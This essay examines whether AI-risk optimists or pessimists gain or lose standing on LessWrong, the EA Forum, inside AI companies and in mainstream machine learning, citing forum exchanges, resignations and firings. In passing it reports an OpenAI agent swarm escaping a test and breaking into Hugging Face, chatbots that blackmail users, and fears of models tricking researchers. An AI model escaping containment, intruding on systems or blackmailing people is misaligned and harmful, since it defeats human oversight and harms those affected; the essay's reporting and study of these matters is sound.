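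Pope suspected that Soares had skimmed the essay, recognised some familiar words and "regurgitated your cached responses". If so, the habit described in the previous section had led Soares to give an old answer to a new argument. But another commenter pointed out that the essay's own examples were about making moral judgements, not about caring, so Soares's reading had some basis. Soares had also said that his reply was a quick take, posted because he had nothing more polished. He dismissed the essay on what he took to be its merits, and we can't tell from the exchange whether a careful reading would have changed his mind.

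Another LessWrong user, an optimist, described having the same argument repeatedly. The optimist would say that chatbots like GPT-4 follow people's intentions, which should make everyone somewhat more hopeful. The other person would say that the optimist had misunderstood, because nobody had claimed it would be hard to make an AI *understand* human values. The optimist would reply that chatbots also act on those values, and would hear the same correction again.

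A pessimist with a p(doom) above 50% then offered a better answer. He said theorists had always expected AI systems to behave well while they were too weak to seize power, and quoted a long passage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that describes people taking false comfort from this. He added that recent progress, including chatbots, had repeatedly made him more hopeful about the technical problem. The optimist still disagreed but called this a reasonable point of view. The pessimists had a real argument but had often answered the optimist with a stock phrase instead.

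In a comment on Soares's post, Belrose said that she, Pope and "the others in the Optimist community" were working on further replies to the pessimists. One LessWrong member objected to the name, writing that most people who have thought about advanced AI don't consider themselves part of an optimist or a pessimist community, and that talking as if they did could create a division between friends. Another user also disliked the name but accused the first of "playing dumb". This user said that the rationalist and effective-altruist communities *are* pessimistic, and that Belrose and Pope had chosen the name in reaction to that.

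The first member listed people who didn't seem to fit. Besides Shah and Christiano, the list included the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put his estimate at around 33%, and the researcher John Wentworth, who in 2021 had given his own alignment plan a better than even chance of working in time. The member thought the common factor was that they took alignment seriously, and added that people the member knew had reconsidered because of some of Belrose's and Pope's arguments.

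Both sides were partly right, because they were using different comparisons. The list shows that these communities don't require everyone to hold the same estimate, but a one-in-three chance that everyone dies is optimistic only compared with the view that it's almost inevitable.

The name may also have caused trouble because, as one commenter noted, optimism sounds morally better than pessimism. Belrose and Pope were asking readers to judge their arguments about neural networks, but the name implied something unflattering about anyone who disagreed.

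### Leaving, and staying for the last 1%

Alex Turner, who had complained about researchers making a show of gloom on a panel, largely withdrew from LessWrong in November 2024. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, he wrote that the site and parts of the rationality community didn't meet his standards for "discourse, truth-seeking, charity, and community health". He said he would keep cross-posting his work there but, with a few exceptions, would not read or answer comments.

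"Charity" here means reading other people generously, and it's the closest Turner comes to saying that users dismissed him. He left the details for later. His new site describes one disagreement. He thinks the rationalist case for AI risk depends on loose analogies, such as drawing conclusions about AI training from human evolution, and he offered $50 to anyone who caught him making an unsupported analogy. The announcement doesn't include an example of users treating him badly, so we can't judge whether they had rejected his arguments fairly, but LessWrong did lose a critic who had written 120 posts.

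In *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, from around 2025, the LessWrong user Deep reported a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure of alignment by default, meaning that ordinary development methods would probably produce AI that does what people intend. Whenever the researcher told people this, they pressed him to stay in the field, asking whether he was really more than 99% sure and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

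Deep accepted that 1% of an enormous loss is still enormous, but objected that the researcher's top priority had just become "arguably 100x less important". Suppose the researcher's work would remove a tenth of the risk. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points if catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain, but by only a tenth of a point if the risk is 1%. The work might still be the best use of his time, but the difference is a good reason to look at what else he could do.

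As Deep tells it, these people didn't argue that alignment was harder than the researcher thought. They didn't mind his belief as long as it didn't change what he did. This fits badly with the idea that optimists are dismissed because their arguments are weak, since nobody seems to have discussed the arguments, but it is a secondhand account of one researcher's experience. The first person to comment on Deep's post did address the belief, pointing out that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Deep agreed that people should be much less certain than 99%.

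The same reasoning applies to estimates far below 1%. A commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a LessWrong post from around the start of 2026, argued that people should be "jumping up and down and yelling" at a p(doom) of even 0.01%. An average mammal species lasts about a million years, or roughly 10,000 human lifetimes. Extinction would therefore mean losing about 10,000 times as many lives as a disaster that killed nearly everyone alive but left a few to rebuild. A 0.01% chance of extinction is thus about as bad as the certainty of such a disaster.

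Another commenter, whose p(doom) was about 60%, replied that this depends on caring about distant generations. For someone who cares mainly about people close to them, extinction might be as bad as losing a hundred family members. A 0.01% chance of that over 20 years would then be as bad as a 1% chance of losing one of them, which is easy to ignore. If a community agrees with the first commenter, an optimist can convince everyone that extinction is unlikely and still be told that nothing has changed.

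### Who is being polite?

Yudkowsky has suggested that politeness makes other people sound less worried than they are. His own message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Many effective altruists say instead that it's hard to predict whether it will kill everyone, but that the chance is worryingly high and the world isn't prepared. Yudkowsky seemed to think this milder message owed a lot to what people feel they can say "in polite company".

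Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI, answered him on the EA Forum around the start of 2025. He said that since 2010 he had judged from the arguments that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, but that he was more agnostic once he gave weight to what others believed. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about technologies nobody yet understands, and much less because of social effects on what either of them said. He also wanted people who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly.

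titotal, a pseudonymous sceptic, replied that politeness did affect the milder statement, but in the opposite direction. There was "massive social pressure" in effective altruism to take AI risk and the doomers' arguments seriously. titotal didn't think it was uncommon for somebody who secretly suspected that it was all nonsense to say something like the milder version to keep the peace. This would be preference falsification by sceptics.

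There are three accounts of the same sentence. Yudkowsky thinks people who say it are hiding how frightened they are, titotal thinks they are hiding how unconvinced they are, and Muehlhauser says he means it. All three could be right about different speakers. One reply suggested that sceptics tone themselves down among effective altruists, while believers do so everywhere else. But titotal was describing what other people secretly think, gave no examples, and openly expressed the doubts that people are supposedly under pressure to hide.

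Linch, a regular contributor, pointed out that people at either end of a debate often feel that others malign or censor them. If most of a group wants a minimum wage of $15 an hour, the member who wants $0 and the member who wants $40 may both feel pressure to moderate their views. Linch added that reducing this pressure takes active effort. The comparison makes titotal's experience more believable, but also weaker evidence that the group gives extra respect to high estimates, because sceptics would feel pressure in any group where most people disagreed with them.

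Matthew Barnett, who also leans towards scepticism, hadn't felt the pressure, at least not strongly. He thought people had largely ignored his arguments but hadn't maligned or censored his views much. Linch replied that Barnett sounded sceptical but gave probabilities fairly close to the community's median. Linch contrasted him with titotal and another user, Vasco Grilo, whose probabilities were closer to the lifetime risk of dying from lightning than from heart disease. Grilo confirmed this, putting the chance of human extinction within ten years at about one in a million.

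Barnett answered that his p(doom) estimate was a poor measure of how much his views differed from everyone else's. He would accept somewhat more risk in exchange for faster AI progress, and he was largely comfortable with humans losing control to AI. He called the first view more or less taboo in effective altruism. If he's right, someone with an ordinary p(doom) can still hold other opinions that do more harm to their standing.

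Grilo got a mixed reception in the same discussion. He suggested asking people with very high estimates whether they were borrowing money for safety work, since they wouldn't expect to be around to repay it all. Somebody answered, "Fraud is bad," though another user explained that it wouldn't be fraud. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said the two forums had been over this many dozens of times. Borrowers can't spend the money without losing the means to repay it if the world survives, so no loan lets them gain much by predicting doom. This is the best example in the exchange of an optimist's idea that had already been answered, though not quite completely. Grilo could quote Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known pessimist who had left his family's student loans unpaid and bought a car on credit for the reason Grilo gave.

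A sceptic can also be popular. In *JWS's Shortform*, JWS gave informal end-of-year awards on the EA Forum and named both Grilo and Barnett among the posters of the year, praising Grilo's "amazing sincerity and thoroughness". JWS is only one user, but this suggests that a tiny p(doom) doesn't by itself ruin a person's standing there.

### From sceptic to "traitor"

In 2025 Barnett and two former colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. This gave people a stronger reason to be angry with him. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called him a "sellout and traitor" on X.

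Barnett complained on the EA Forum that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value and that the reaction was cult-like. Several users thought Elmore had been unreasonable, and some denied that she spoke for the movement. One noted that Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI for more than two years, so it made little sense to accuse him of betraying a cause he had never joined. Another found his defence unpersuasive but asked people not to vote his comment below zero, because it deserved to be heard.

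Barnett's critics said the disagreement was no longer academic, since he was now building something. They were also angry about money, because Epoch had received funds from people concerned about AI safety, and some users suspected that Mechanize would exploit what its founders had learned there. Barnett said he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, and that the company didn't plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work. One critic worried that funders would now hesitate to support forecasting groups with a range of opinions, which could leave future optimists with fewer places to work.

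By Linch's account, Barnett lost standing with these people for starting a company they considered dangerous, not for his p(doom), which had been unremarkable. Someone with a p(doom) of 80% who had done the same might well have faced worse.

That November the three founders published the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book described earlier. They objected that a theory which predicts nothing about present-day AI can't be tested. The book's supporting material cites chatbots that blackmail people or praise Hitler as evidence of "alien drives", but the founders replied that these are recognisably human vices. They also argued that evolution can influence behaviour only through genes, whereas AI training adjusts the whole network, so developers should get roughly what they train for. Though they had been dismissed as naive themselves, they dismissed the book as having more in common with theology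 than with science.

Grilo's repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the EA Forum in January 2026 started a long discussion. Some critical replies addressed its reasoning. One reader argued that the most dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so the lack of evidence from today's systems proves little. Nick Laing found the essay's arguments reasonable, though he disputed its claim that the book offered no meaningful evidence. His "big problem" was that the founders were "so motivated" that he struggled to read them in good faith, given that their business depends on accelerating AI.

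Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic who had encouraged Grilo to share the essay, answered that this applied to both sides. MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and its donors might stop giving if the two men announced that the danger was small. Thomas Kwa, who had worked at MIRI, said that those sums were ordinary for the AI industry, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. But he agreed with Bouchard that the founders had formed their views before starting the company.

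Barnett made the same point in his own defence. He had written hundreds of comments and posts against the usual case for AI risk since at least 2023, when he had no plans for a company. This is fairly good evidence, because at that time he stood to gain little money from his opinions and took some risk with his reputation among the people he was arguing with. He added that people generally overestimate the influence of money on views like these, and that "peer effects" and the incentives of a person's social group matter far more. Those pressures may affect him too, now that his closest colleagues also work on speeding up AI.

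One LessWrong user called the essay a high-quality critique and said they hadn't seen anyone share or discuss it there. Another guessed that this was because of the founders' conduct, and said they were less interested in engaging with someone's other work if that person had argued dishonestly. This user had also implied that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize, but withdrew the claim when a reader asked for evidence. A third user found parts of the essay very reasonable and suspected that the founders hadn't posted it themselves because they expected a hostile reception.

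However, at least one member, S.K., answered the essay paragraph by paragraph. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. conceded that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor was "an unfortunate quirk" but denied that it made his arguments any less relevant. The defence that optimists lose on merit fits this reply well, but it doesn't fit the user who had stopped engaging because of who the founders were.

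### Optimists in 2026

*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* suggests that LessWrong had by then become fairly comfortable with moderate good news. Its writer noticed that some people were growing more optimistic, but thought the casual optimists "aren't doing a great job of arguing their case". The writer said it isn't enough to observe that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is nice, because further training might still produce an AI with dangerous goals. The writer offered a better argument, that the first AI systems to transform the economy might be rather stupid in many ways, and therefore easier to control and to use for safety research.

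The replies were civil. Some agreed, while others objected that much more capable systems would soon follow, or that safety research also helps people trying to make AI more powerful. But the writer had made the optimists' case at little risk of seeming naive, while calling a p(doom) of 50% "totally reasonable" and denying that alignment would be solved by default. The exchange is a good example of how to bring hopeful news to worried people, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat someone who wasn't worried.

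Bouchard was much further from the consensus and had a much worse experience. Bouchard sees a well under 0.05% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will arrive in the next decade. Bouchard wrote a post criticising the EA community's reasoning about AGI and complained of made-up graphs and failed predictions. The philosopher Richard Chappell asked in reply whether Bouchard was assuming that we should plan only for the most likely future and ignore unlikely disasters. Bouchard had been writing about unlikely disasters for at least a decade and was exasperated to have the basic argument explained again. Chappell maintained that he had responded reasonably to what the post said.

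This reverses the usual complaint about optimists. Here the believer raised a standard point, and the sceptic felt that anyone familiar with the subject would already have considered it. Chappell may have been right that the post invited the question, but sceptics can evidently also tire of objections they think they have answered.

In January 2026 the EA Forum's moderators limited Bouchard to two comments a week. Bouchard believed they wanted a more collaborative forum with less criticism, and described putting up with insults, accusations of bad faith and mocking laughter emojis. A moderator strongly disagreed and said critical voices were a crucial part of the community. He said the limit was a response to how Bouchard disagreed with people, including repeated sneering and a stream of long comments that were tiring to answer. He added that Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of the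 words on the forum in a week.

Other users were divided. One, who expected to disagree with Bouchard about AI, thought the punishment was unjustified and said that people on the other side of these arguments had sometimes behaved worse. An infrequent visitor thanked the moderators because long disputes discouraged people with little time from joining in. The moderator's explanation is plausible, especially because Grilo holds an equally extreme view and was still posting freely. But the two explanations could reinforce each other, since someone who faces many critics will write more replies than any one of them and may well become more irritable.

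Bouchard later reported having "about 99% given up" on the forum. Even if the moderators were entirely right, a sceptic with one of the lowest estimates on the site has mostly stopped writing there. This selection effect makes the average view among those who remain a little more pessimistic without anyone changing their mind.

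## Is measured optimism rewarded inside AI companies?

In a forum discussion after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, Nate Soares complained about how safety researchers at AI companies talk in public. He thought listeners to alignment podcasts mostly heard "lots of cheerful optimism", with none of the horror that a chance of catastrophe above 5% deserves. He wanted researchers who agreed with him to mention, almost as an aside, that the situation was crazy and it would be better if everyone stopped.

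Critics like Soares suspect that the respected tone inside the companies is "hard but solvable". On this view, colleagues listen to a researcher who takes the danger seriously and has a plan she expects to help, but sideline one who thinks no such plan will work. A member of the team that runs LessWrong estimated that more than half of the talent in AI safety works at the leading companies, and thought that the companies' incentives therefore strongly influence how hard the whole field believes alignment is. The writer presented this as an impression and gave no examples.

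A researcher may say "hard but solvable" because she believes it, and she may be right. To show that companies reward the phrase, we would need to compare how colleagues treat people who say it with how they treat people who don't. Nearly all the available evidence is anecdotal, and much of it concerns what staff can say publicly rather than their standing at work.

### What staff can say on a podcast

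Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Soares he guessed that large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause an embarrassing headline. He thought someone who kept calling for a halt to AI development would probably lose that permission, perhaps after a warning. He didn't think a company would fire an employee for the opinion, though it might if the employee kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions.

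Nanda said that in interviews he tries to say only true things, takes care with the more provocative ones, and avoids some topics. He was sad that listeners who thought he was speaking his mind fully might draw the wrong conclusions. Listeners could be misled this way even if everything they heard was true. Suppose a researcher has six hopeful beliefs about AI and four alarming ones. If she leaves out three of the alarming ones, her audience hears six reasons for hope and only one for worry.

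Nanda thought people could be much more open inside the company. He suggested that a researcher who wanted to change the culture should argue her case in a memo or in company-wide chat channels, where many colleagues would see it and the risk was lower. If he is right, a researcher could tell everyone at work that she expects a disaster and keep her standing, but get into trouble for saying the same thing on a popular podcast, because the company would be penalising bad publicity regardless of her p(doom).

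Nanda did worry that senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. He was sure this had already happened to some degree, because leaders at other companies had watched several waves of safety staff leave OpenAI. A researcher who voiced her fears would then hurt her colleagues' standing as well as her own, so even colleagues who shared those fears would have a reason to want her to express them less strongly.

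Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, used to agree with Nanda but came to agree with Soares. He recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he was at OpenAI, and less at DeepMind. Looking back, he often couldn't find anything specific worth fearing. For a time he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He thought very few people in such places act on their own beliefs, because almost everyone is watching everyone else.

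Ngo's account suggests that staff expect a penalty for speaking out but overestimate it. Nervous employees can stay quiet for years even if no manager punishes anybody. Soares noted an exception to his own complaint, since Evan Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep working at Anthropic.

### Amodei on "doomerism"

Hubinger's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told readers to avoid "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He meant the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called both false and self-fulfilling, and more generally a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He contrasted it with the analytic and sober thinking that many people had done for years. He also wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, but that we had to face the situation without illusions.

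This is very close to "hard but solvable". An employee wouldn't need a low p(doom) to sound like Amodei, who has spoken of a 25% chance that things go really badly. She would need to be calm and to think that effort could help, which would be harder for someone at 99%. By calling the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, Amodei implied that people who spread it make a disaster more likely, which is a worse accusation than being wrong.

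In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he was "pretty sick of it" and accused Amodei of trying to look like the sensible middle ground while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" or sounds too weird. Mowshowitz is right that the passage discourages certain ways of talking, but a chief executive's advice to the public is only indirect evidence of how his company treats an employee who ignores it.

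Eight months later Amodei sounded much more alarmed. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months, and that companies had to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called for a slowdown. Amodei also complained that critics accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" when it warns about risks.

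He thought the danger had grown, but he still expected work on it to help. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research, before AI became critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. He also maintained that proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He gave the people who made those proposals no credit for being early, but he objected to their timing rather than their tone.

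### Alarm from senior staff

Anthropic's staff seem free to express pessimism about AI. When the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose visited the company in 2023, employees talked openly about their dread of what AI might do. In September 2026, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported a more surprising response from colleagues who had stayed.

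Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and in the same post he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He was still Anthropic's alignment lead in late November, so he evidently didn't lose his job over the post, but it's harder to know from outside whether he lost any influence.

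Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also replied to Coxon. Speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If pessimism held back careers, we would expect the opposite. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more about the most powerful systems, or because they joined when the company was small and attracted mainly worried people. But they may also feel safer admitting their worry, in which case some junior staff are hiding the same fears. Marks was giving his impression, and we would need anonymous answers from both senior and junior staff to tell which explanation is right.

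Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible. This is one man's comparison, made as he was leaving in protest. If it is accurate, employees at one company might be impressed by a p(doom) that would puzzle employees at the other.

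Alarm had already spread well beyond Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Some added stronger comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

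So employees at several companies could express serious worry under their own names, though signing is fairly safe when your chief scientist has signed. The statement also began with the hope of "a dramatically better future" and gave no probability of doom, and its only request was that the US government support work on tools for slowing AI development. People who put the probability of doom at 2% and at 80% could both agree to that. Nanda had earlier said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly asked the world to shut down every AI company, including their own. The statement doesn't test his prediction, because its request is much milder.

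At a company like Anthropic, giving a higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe may therefore raise a researcher's status only up to a point. A safety researcher who says 0.1% might seem not to understand why the company exists, while one who says 15% would sound like her managers. If she said 99%, she might sound like the people Amodei warned against. This would fit the public statements, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking employees how they judge colleagues with different estimates.

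### Doubting the methods

Employees can also disagree about whether current research is useful, and their views on this may affect their standing more than their p(doom) does. Rohin Shah, the optimist mentioned earlier who works on safety at Google DeepMind, said in a LessWrong discussion that much of the field's current work could be what prevents a catastrophe. His examples included monitoring the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. He conceded that researchers might not know in advance whether such methods would succeed, but he thought that the vast majority of progress comes from practical engineering like this.

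Hubinger and Marks were less hopeful than Shah about what the field has achieved. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This is compatible with Shah's position, since methods that only nudge today's systems might still be enough. But the two positions give very different impressions of how solvable the problem is. All three men hold senior safety jobs, so a company researcher doesn't have to sound as hopeful as Shah to be trusted with a team.

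Shah was arguing with Ngo, who had said that large parts of the field weren't even aiming for work that could solve misalignment. Ngo wanted more research that would explain something fundamental about intelligence, so that people could tell in advance whether a solution would work. He was unsure whether much of the other safety work did good or harm.

Shah had inferred from all this that Ngo's p(doom) was high. Ngo, who put it below 50%, objected that Shah had been "rounding me off to doomerism", and admitted that he had done something similar by treating his opponents as people who had given up. Shah said he was "actively surprised" by the estimate, because people who consider engineering useless usually expect doom and Ngo's writing resembled theirs.

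Shah and Ngo had followed each other's work for years, but Shah still misjudged Ngo's estimate from his tone and his taste in research. Colleagues who know each other less well probably make the same mistake more often. For example, a researcher with a p(doom) of 15% might tell a team that its monitoring method will fail against smarter systems. The team may label her a doomer and stop inviting her to meetings. She would feel that the company punishes pessimism about AI, but people in any workplace can resent a colleague who says their project is pointless.

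### Who joins and who leaves

Even if AI companies treated optimists and pessimists alike, their safety teams would probably sound more hopeful than the companies' critics. Nanda said that someone very worried about AI should join a leading company only if they think doing so will reduce the risk overall. People who follow this advice and join must believe that working at a company can help. Those who think only a worldwide halt would save us have little reason to apply.

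The selection effect could be large. Suppose 100 people want to work on AI safety, half with a p(doom) of 20% and half with a p(doom) of 90%. If 30 of the first group and 5 of the second take company jobs, the average p(doom) is 30% inside the companies and about 68% among the 65 people outside, even though nobody has changed their mind or felt any pressure.

Departures can widen the gap. Coxon left because he thought neither of his employers was behaving responsibly. Soares told Nanda that if a company stopped its researchers from publicly admitting how dangerous the situation was, those researchers could probably do more good elsewhere. Each pessimist who leaves makes the remaining team a little more optimistic on average. "Hard but solvable" also looks more like an official line once the colleagues who would have disagreed with it have gone.

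Those who stay may also have sincere reasons for hope. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, though Nolan adds that the consequences can be more severe when they don't. An employee who sees this every day could reasonably become more optimistic. Optimism is also convenient for her, since it lets her enjoy her work and think well of her employer. To separate the effects of evidence and convenience, researchers would have to follow employees from before they joined and compare their private estimates with those of similar people who saw the same evidence but worked elsewhere. The surveys discussed in a later section can't do this because they compare employers at a single moment.

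### The OpenAI dismissals

Some employees have more specific grounds for fear than the miasma Ngo described. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for better whistleblower protection. Details of how OpenAI had fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also emerged that month, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, stressed that they came from Aschenbrenner himself.

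A more serious dispute began in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, and the July statement popularized the term.

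OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave few details, but told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also told NPR that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator.

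The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He called the firings "pretextual". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

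Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both accounts are about how the three researchers handled information and dealt with outside organisations. None of the researchers says that OpenAI objected to their p(doom), or that colleagues had stopped listening to them because they sounded gloomy. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it.

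Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that until the week of their dismissal, people at the company "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is testimony against the claim that OpenAI had long rewarded hopeful talk, and it is more credible because they had good reason to be angry with the company. But they also had a reason to describe the old culture as open, since their defence is that they had followed its normal rules.

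They feared that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so some may say less about safety. The letter has no examples of anyone who had become less willing to speak, and its writers no longer worked at OpenAI, so they couldn't observe this themselves. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included publicly reaffirming a culture where staff can raise concerns.

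### Staff and executives in November

Six weeks later, employees were still telling reporters about their fears. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

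This makes it unlikely that everyone at these companies has to sound hopeful to be taken seriously. An employee who voices a fear that many colleagues share probably won't seem strange to them. But two dozen sources are a small and probably unrepresentative part of two large workforces, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. More importantly, the article doesn't say whether the employees who want to stop training have as much influence as those who think the problem is fixable.

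Mills quotes an anonymous researcher on the danger of being tricked by smarter models. The anonymity is weak evidence that the researcher feared a penalty for pessimism, because employees who discuss confidential models with the press would want to hide their names even if their managers agreed with them.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic replied that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. If the employees are right, the people who decide promotions may prefer a more hopeful tone than a researcher's colleagues do. A researcher who says that a new model is too dangerous to release could then earn her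 team's respect but lose standing with the managers who want to sell the model.

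## When are pessimists called alarmist in mainstream machine learning?

In the 2010s, a machine learning researcher who warned that AI might destroy humanity risked ridicule. Early in 2016 a Washington think tank gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Around the same time Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compared fear of extinction by AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 profile of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describes both episodes and suggests that anyone who voiced urgent fears in those years would "get laughed out of the lab".

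Ng's joke contains an argument. Nobody can usefully work on overcrowding on Mars because nobody lives there, and Ng seemed to think dangerous AI was just as remote. Many researchers had reason to agree, because building products had taught them how hard it would be to make a machine that could do everything a person can. Someone who disagreed could rebut the joke by showing that such machines were closer than Ng believed. This makes it a substantive judgement, though a rude one, rather than a social sanction, which penalizes people for expressing a view however good their argument is.

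When David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, began to specialise in AI safety around 2021, he worried that companies would be less willing to hire his students. He also feared that his own opportunities might dry up if he "came across as some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". He did not describe anyone actually losing a job. He was more definite about early 2023, when thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks of AI. He said people dismissed the researchers "pretty consistently" as "a bunch of weird nerds". If he is right, this was a social sanction, since people who fit that description may well know something about AI.

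### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, spent years dismissing the danger that people could lose control of machines smarter than themselves. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns of this danger, and he understood the argument but carried on as before. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains that he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening. It also seemed difficult to him to design safety measures for machines that nobody could yet describe.

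When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he later cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed a letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

He describes private distress and says little about what colleagues thought of him. He had built his career and identity around the idea that his research did good, and it hurt to think that it might do enormous harm. He told TIME it was like learning that you had been building a bomb. (A BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying so.) He thinks people naturally brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. A researcher might therefore call pessimists alarmist to protect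 her opinion of herself, even if no colleague were listening.

Bengio also does not say that he once kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Joshi's argument about social rewards implies that Bengio might not have noticed such a fear. But his view changed soon after the evidence did, as we would expect if it had rested mainly on his estimate of how far away human-level AI was.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He had been trying to design AI that used less energy by working more like a brain, and had come to believe that digital systems were better at learning and sharing what they knew. Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his media relations at Google, gently warned him that joining the prophets of doom could overshadow his other achievements. Hinton told Toronto Life, "I don't really care about my legacy," and he thought the best thing to do with a good reputation was to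 squander it.

Brindle warned Hinton that he would lose status, but he seems to have gained an audience. He received more than a thousand interview requests within months, and Canada's prime minister invited him to dinner. The AI researcher Jeff Clune called his warning a "thunderclap" and said that people rarely see someone change sides. Hinton was 75 and retired, with a stronger reputation to draw on than almost anyone in the field, while Duvenaud, at the same university, still had students who needed jobs. The researchers who suffered most for giving early warnings have probably never been profiled in a magazine, so the best-known accounts may understate how much speaking up hurt people.

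Some critics also thought Hinton had spoken too late. Technology Times reports that some people blamed him for not leaving Google earlier, as some of his colleagues had. He told the same interviewer that it might be best not to talk about existential risks at all.

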